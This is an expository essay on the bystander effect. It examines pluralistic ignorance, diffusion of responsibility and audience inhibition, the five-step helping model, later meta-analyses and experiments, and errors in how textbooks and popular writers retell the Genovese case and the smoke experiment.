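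A sudden crash makes people jump before they can hide their alarm. Two students facing each other would each have seen the other jump and known that he was alarmed too. Students facing away from each other could not see this and had only the silence that followed to judge by. Diffusion of responsibility cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of pair, since both contained two people who could share the duty to help. The samples were small, but a gap of 60 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. The result also helps to explain why people so often stayed in their seats in the smoke experiment. The smoke came in quietly and gradually while the men were looking at their questionnaires, so they had time to compose themselves before they looked at one another.

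Pluralistic ignorance is a narrower idea than "people do less when they can see each other". Seeing other people discourages a witness from acting when those people look calm, but it may do little to discourage action, or may even encourage it, when they look alarmed.

In *Help in a Crisis* (1976), Latané and Darley tried to separate all three processes in one experiment. They put witnesses to an apparently severe electric shock in different rooms linked by closed-circuit television, which let them vary separately whether a participant could see another witness and whether that witness could see him. When a participant knew of another witness but neither could see the other, only diffusion of responsibility could hold him back. If he could watch the other witness doing nothing but was not on camera himself, social influence could affect him too. If he was on camera but could not see the other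 witness, audience inhibition could affect him instead of social influence. When the two could see each other, all three processes could operate. Participants helped most when they were alone, less when they merely knew of another witness, less again when they could either see or be seen, and least when both were true. Each process therefore seems to contribute to the bystander effect, and none accounts for all of it.

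The television links varied what witnesses could see. The effect of what they hear from each other seems more complicated. Nida writes that talking to the others present can make clear what is happening and so eliminate the bystander effect. Korte (1970), in *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, expected something similar and found the reverse. Sixty men at Harvard's summer school each took part in a discussion over an intercom, and partway through they heard the experimenter have what sounded like a serious asthma attack. Some then heard the other two participants say, in alarm, that he seemed to be choking. Others heard them remark that he was probably all right, and the rest heard nothing from them. Korte counted a man as helping if he left his room and found the experimenter.

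Pluralistic ignorance implies that alarmed voices should produce the most help and casual ones the least. Instead, 55 per cent of the men helped when they heard nothing from the others, 40 per cent when the others played the attack down and 35 per cent when the others were alarmed. Alarm seemed to reduce helping even among the half of the men whom Korte had told that the other two were strapped to recording equipment and could not get up. This counts against the explanation that an alarmed voice led the men to expect the speaker to act. Korte reported that the men who heard nothing were significantly more helpful than either of the other groups, but that result comes from analysing six percentages, each based on ten men. When the men are counted individually, 11 out of 20 helped after silence and 7 out of 20 after alarm, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment does not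 refute the idea of pluralistic ignorance, but it does not support the claim that talking removes the problem.

One of Korte's participants stayed in his room during the attack and wrote down his thoughts. He suspected that it was staged, supposed that the other two could deal with it if it was not, and asked himself, "should I just feel stupid or guilty for the rest of my life?" His notes describe doubt about the event, reliance on other people and fear of looking foolish. A real witness may feel all three at once, though experimenters can separate them by varying who can see whom.

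An audience can sometimes encourage helping. Stalder points out that most people think helping is the right thing to do, and that being in public can make them more anxious to meet that standard. This depends on whether the situation clearly calls for help. People risk embarrassment by getting up when the need is unclear, but staying seated may be more embarrassing once it is clear. Stalder suggests that when witnesses can see each other, the inaction of others makes the need for help less clear and may even make doing nothing look like the expected behaviour.

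People in trouble can make it clear that they want help by calling for it. In another experiment with an apparently injured workman, 81 per cent of students went to him when he cried out for help, but only 29 per cent did when he just groaned. Differences in how much pain the students thought he was in could not explain the gap. Students who heard only groans had to work out for themselves whether he wanted help.

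## The five-step model and its place in textbooks

In *The unresponsive bystander* (1970), Latané and Darley described helping as a series of decisions. The witness must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for acting, decide how to help, and carry out the help. Someone who hears groans from the next room, for example, has noticed that something is wrong but still has to decide whether anyone needs help. The first three steps were already in the 1968 smoke paper. Some teaching material still includes only those three, such as Macmillan's textbook figure *The decision-making process for bystander intervention*, which ends when the witness feels responsible.

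Nida writes that Latané and Darley started from the reasons why nobody should expect bystanders to help. Helping can be risky, emergencies happen fast, and few people are prepared for them. Students who use an open textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, read that it is "pretty amazing that anyone helps at all".

### Where help can fail

Each of the three explanations for the bystander effect belongs mainly to one step.

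| Step | What failure looks like | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | The witness is looking at a questionnaire | None of the three |
| Interpret it as an emergency | The witness takes smoke for steam | Pluralistic ignorance |
| Take responsibility | The witness supposes that another listener will go | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Decide how to help | The witness can't choose between stepping in and fetching someone | None of the three |
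| Carry out the help | The witness knows what to do but is afraid of looking foolish | Audience inhibition |

The barriers match the steps only loosely. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (Vázquez-González, Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of barriers to helping in sexual assaults that puts audience inhibition last, as the table does. But the wish to look composed also contributes to pluralistic ignorance at the second step, and the presence of other people can delay noticing, as it did in the smoke experiment.

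Since each step depends on the one before, modest losses compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone witness gets through each step they reach 90 per cent of the time. The chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the presence of others lowers the figure to 60 per cent for interpretation and for responsibility, while the other three steps stay at 90 per cent, the chance that this witness helps drops to 0.9³ × 0.6², or 26 per cent.

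Three such witnesses who decided independently would give the victim a 60 per cent chance of help, about the same as one lone witness. But witnesses who can see one another may not interpret the event independently. Suppose that all three see an emergency 60 per cent of the time and all three dismiss it the other 40 per cent. If they see an emergency, each helps with a probability of 0.9³ × 0.6, or 44 per cent. Each witness still helps 26 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one of them does is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.56³), or 49 per cent. The victim is therefore less likely to get help when witnesses make the same mistake together than when they make it separately. This may be part of why having more witnesses made up for each one's reluctance in the seizure experiment but not in the smoke experiment.

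### Do people go through the steps?

Lumen Learning's edition of the same open textbook says that many studies have tested the model and that there is "substantial support" for it. That phrase is fair if it means that what happens at each of the first three steps affects whether people help, but it overstates the evidence that people go through five steps in order.

An experimenter who records only who helped cannot tell at which step the others stopped. In the invented example, 26 per cent of people help whichever two steps fall to 60 per cent, so each step needs its own measurement. In the smoke experiment, Latané and Darley timed when people noticed the smoke and afterwards asked how they had interpreted it. In the seizure experiment, they inferred that people felt less responsible from how long they took to respond.

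Neither experiment tested the last two steps much, because both made those steps easy. A participant who wanted to help only had to get up and tell somebody. Even so, 18 of the 65 people who filled in Darley and Latané's checklist after the seizure ticked "I didn't know what to do", and 26 ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening". The first answer corresponds roughly to trouble deciding how to help and the second to trouble interpreting the event, but neither was significantly more common in the larger groups.

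The participants who never left their rooms fit the model worst. Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology*, a page for students, presents every step as a yes-or-no question, with "no" leading to no help. But Darley and Latané thought these participants were still undecided and so had not answered "no" at any step, although their indecision left the victim without help just as a refusal would have.

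The order of the five steps is also doubtful. Several participants in the seizure experiment said aloud that they did not know what to do, and people can worry about how to help before deciding whether they are responsible for helping. If some of the men in the smoke experiment decided that the smoke was harmless only after failing to act, then the last step affected their interpretation. Some people also act without completing the second step. For example, some students reported the smoke without having concluded that there was a fire. The five steps are therefore more useful as a list of points where helping can fail than as a description of how a witness thinks.

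### Teaching the steps

People who design bystander training mostly use the model as a list of steps. Illinois State University, for example, offers sessions on assault and discrimination built around the five steps. A Norwegian programme against sexual harassment in secondary schools is more elaborate and is accompanied by a controlled trial. *Stop Sexual Harassment* (Slaatten, Haugland and colleagues, 2023) describes eight hour-long lessons for pupils aged 13 to 15, six of which correspond to a step in the model. In two lessons, pupils learn to recognise harassment that they may regard as normal teenage behaviour. In another, they consider which behaviour in their own school needs to stop. To learn to take responsibility, they practise telling a teacher, and to learn how to help, they practise signalling disapproval. They are expected to take the fifth step, giving help, after the lessons.

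The researchers randomly assigned 38 schools to receive the lessons straight away or to wait, and planned to survey pupils two and seven months after the lessons. Their 2023 paper is a protocol, which describes the design before the results are in, so it contains no evidence that the lessons work. A fall in harassment would not confirm the five-step model either, because the programme also draws on the theory of planned behaviour, which may explain the fall equally well. In that theory, attitudes, perceived norms and a sense of control shape what people intend to do.

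Vázquez-González and colleagues came closer to measuring individual steps, using written scenarios of street harassment in Spain. Their first study randomly assigned 1,563 people to imagine being the only witness or one of several, and asked how likely they were to confront the harasser, call the police, help the victim or do nothing. In a second study, with 785 people, the researchers also considered how serious participants thought the harassment was and how responsible they felt for intervening, which correspond to the second and third steps. The results suggested that feeling responsible may influence whether bystanders choose to intervene. But all the participants had read a description of the event, so nobody could fail to notice it, and they reported only their intentions. Deciding to act may also make people report feeling more responsible.

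### From two experiments to an established finding

The bystander effect has much better support than the sequence of steps. In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed 56 comparisons between people who faced a situation alone and people who faced it with others. According to FORRT's textbook chapter, people who were alone helped more in 48 of them. About 75 per cent of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53 per cent in groups. If company made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than once in ten million tries. Comparisons from the same laboratory are not independent, and researchers may have left disappointing studies unpublished, but neither problem could easily produce 48 out of 56.

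Peter Fischer and colleagues published a larger review in 2011, combining 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants. The pooled effect was *g* = −0.35, meaning that people with others present scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on helping than people alone. Vázquez-González and colleagues summarise the review as finding a weaker effect when the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, when the risk of helping was physical, and when the bystanders were men. One explanation they cite is that people recognise dangerous emergencies more quickly. In terms of the model, danger makes the situation easier to interpret, which reduces the effect of pluralistic ignorance. Someone about to confront an attacker may also welcome the presence of other bystanders.

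A more recent experiment removed almost all the ambiguity, and the bystander effect remained. *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which Ryuji Oguni and two colleagues published in the journal *Cognition and Emotion*. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. They asked 867 people in Japan to write for five minutes about a time they had felt grateful, a relaxing time with someone, or their morning routine. Each participant then received ten points, later worth money, and could give five of them to someone who had none. Participants made this choice as the only possible giver, as one of three, and as one of five. They knew that one gift was enough and any others would be wasted.

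The more possible givers there were, the fewer people gave. Gratitude made people more generous overall, but their willingness to give fell by nearly the same amount in all three groups. Nobody in the game had to notice a need, interpret it or work out how to help, so the decline cannot have come from those steps. It might have come from a weaker sense of duty, or equally from a sensible calculation, since anyone who gave after another person had given lost five points for nothing. Unlike the two 1968 experiments, the game had no emergency, and participants could think over their answers.

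Other psychologists have studied whether helping depends on who the other people are, as well as how many there are. In an experiment that FORRT describes, Mark Levine and colleagues (2005) had Manchester United supporters write about their love of the team and then come across a jogger who had apparently hurt himself. They were more likely to help him if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a plain one or the shirt of Liverpool, a rival team. When the researchers instead encouraged supporters to think of themselves as football fans in general, the supporters helped the man in the Liverpool shirt as readily as the man in the United shirt, but still gave less help to the man in the plain shirt.

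That experiment concerned the victim's group, but Levine and Simon Crowther (2008) varied the bystanders. They showed people security-camera footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to intervene if they were with other women, and less likely if they were with men. Men were most willing when they were the only man among women. A further study by the same researchers found the same pattern in what people did. An extra witness can therefore raise or lower a person's willingness to help, depending on who everyone is, whereas diffusion of responsibility alone would predict a drop in each case.

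Levine was also one of Manning's two co-authors on the 2007 paper that criticised the story of the 38 witnesses. They argue that the story steered researchers away from studying how groups can help. Earlier writers had feared that crowds would riot. The Genovese story made a crowd's inaction seem just as dangerous, although the witnesses in it were at separate windows, not gathered in a crowd. Latané and Darley encouraged the comparison in 1968, when they wrote that a crowd might force inaction on its members just as it can spread panic. After that, Manning and colleagues say, psychologists mostly looked for ways to overcome the influence of other people and seldom for ways to use it. They name a few exceptions, including a 1983 study by Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer suggesting that a group is less inhibited if its members have become close before an emergency.

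The story clearly came to dominate teaching, but it is hard to show that it also caused a gap in research. Psychologists may have concentrated on inhibition because they kept finding it, and Darley himself had published evidence by 1973 that groups do not always inhibit helping.

### How textbooks tell it

Manning and colleagues examined ten popular undergraduate textbooks published between 1986 and 2005. All ten included the Genovese murder, and seven gave it a separate box, subsection or picture. All ten gave the impression that Genovese died on a street where others could see, and that nobody intervened or called the police until she was dead. Eight suggested that the 38 witnesses had watched from their windows. In Elliot Aronson's *The Social Animal*, which Manning and colleagues chose because they thought it a good book, the neighbours stay at their windows "in fascination" for 30 minutes.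 Some textbook writers mention the shout that drove Moseley off, but treat it as part of the story of inaction. Manning and colleagues suggest that the same version keeps being repeated because textbook writers rely on secondary sources and keep stories simple to hold students' attention.

The books have since improved somewhat. Christopher Ferguson and colleagues checked 24 best-selling American introductory psychology textbooks available in 2012. Nearly half repeated the claim that the Genovese witnesses watched and did nothing, according to Jarrett (2016), in *Introductory psychology textbooks accused of spreading myths and liberal-leaning bias*. Ferguson and Jeffrey Brown later rated 16 introductory books from 2018 and 18 from 2023. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, reports that coverage of the Genovese case became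 more accurate between 2018 and 2023. Across the topics they checked, publishers had often dropped awkward material instead of correcting it. The surveys do not form a single trend, because Manning and colleagues studied books for different readers and the later ratings depended on two professors' judgement.

Some corrections of the Genovese myth contain mistakes themselves. Jarrett's article about errors in textbooks gives the number of witnesses in the myth as 33 instead of 38. *Bystander apathy*, a chapter in an online textbook, states that "Nobody saw any violence", although Andre Picq testified that he saw a man beating Genovese. FORRT's chapter casts doubt on whether any neighbours heard her and failed to alert the police, which goes further than the evidence allows. It also says the seizure experiment had 62 participants, but its figures of 59 women and 13 men add up to 72.

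Writers have also changed details of the experiments. The smoke came through a wall vent, but in Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a popular book on persuasion, and *Bystander Apathy*, an essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, it comes from under a door. This makes the men look more foolish than they were, because many of them took the smoke for vapour from the air conditioning, which would be an odd explanation for smoke from under a door. Yudkowsky does correctly treat the 38 per cent as a share of groups. Reporting it as a share of people would triple the true figure for individuals.

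Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* states that earlier researchers mainly studied the bystander effect by asking people how they would respond. That describes the Spanish scenarios, but not the 1968 experiments. Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment*, a school lesson, ends with the advice to trust your instincts when something goes wrong. This advice would have been little help to the men who stayed in the smoke, because they said afterwards that they had not thought there was a fire.

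Yudkowsky's most consequential slip is to define the bystander effect as larger groups being less likely to act, "not just individually, but collectively". That was true of the groups of three in the smoke experiment, but not of the listeners in the seizure experiment by the end of the seizure.
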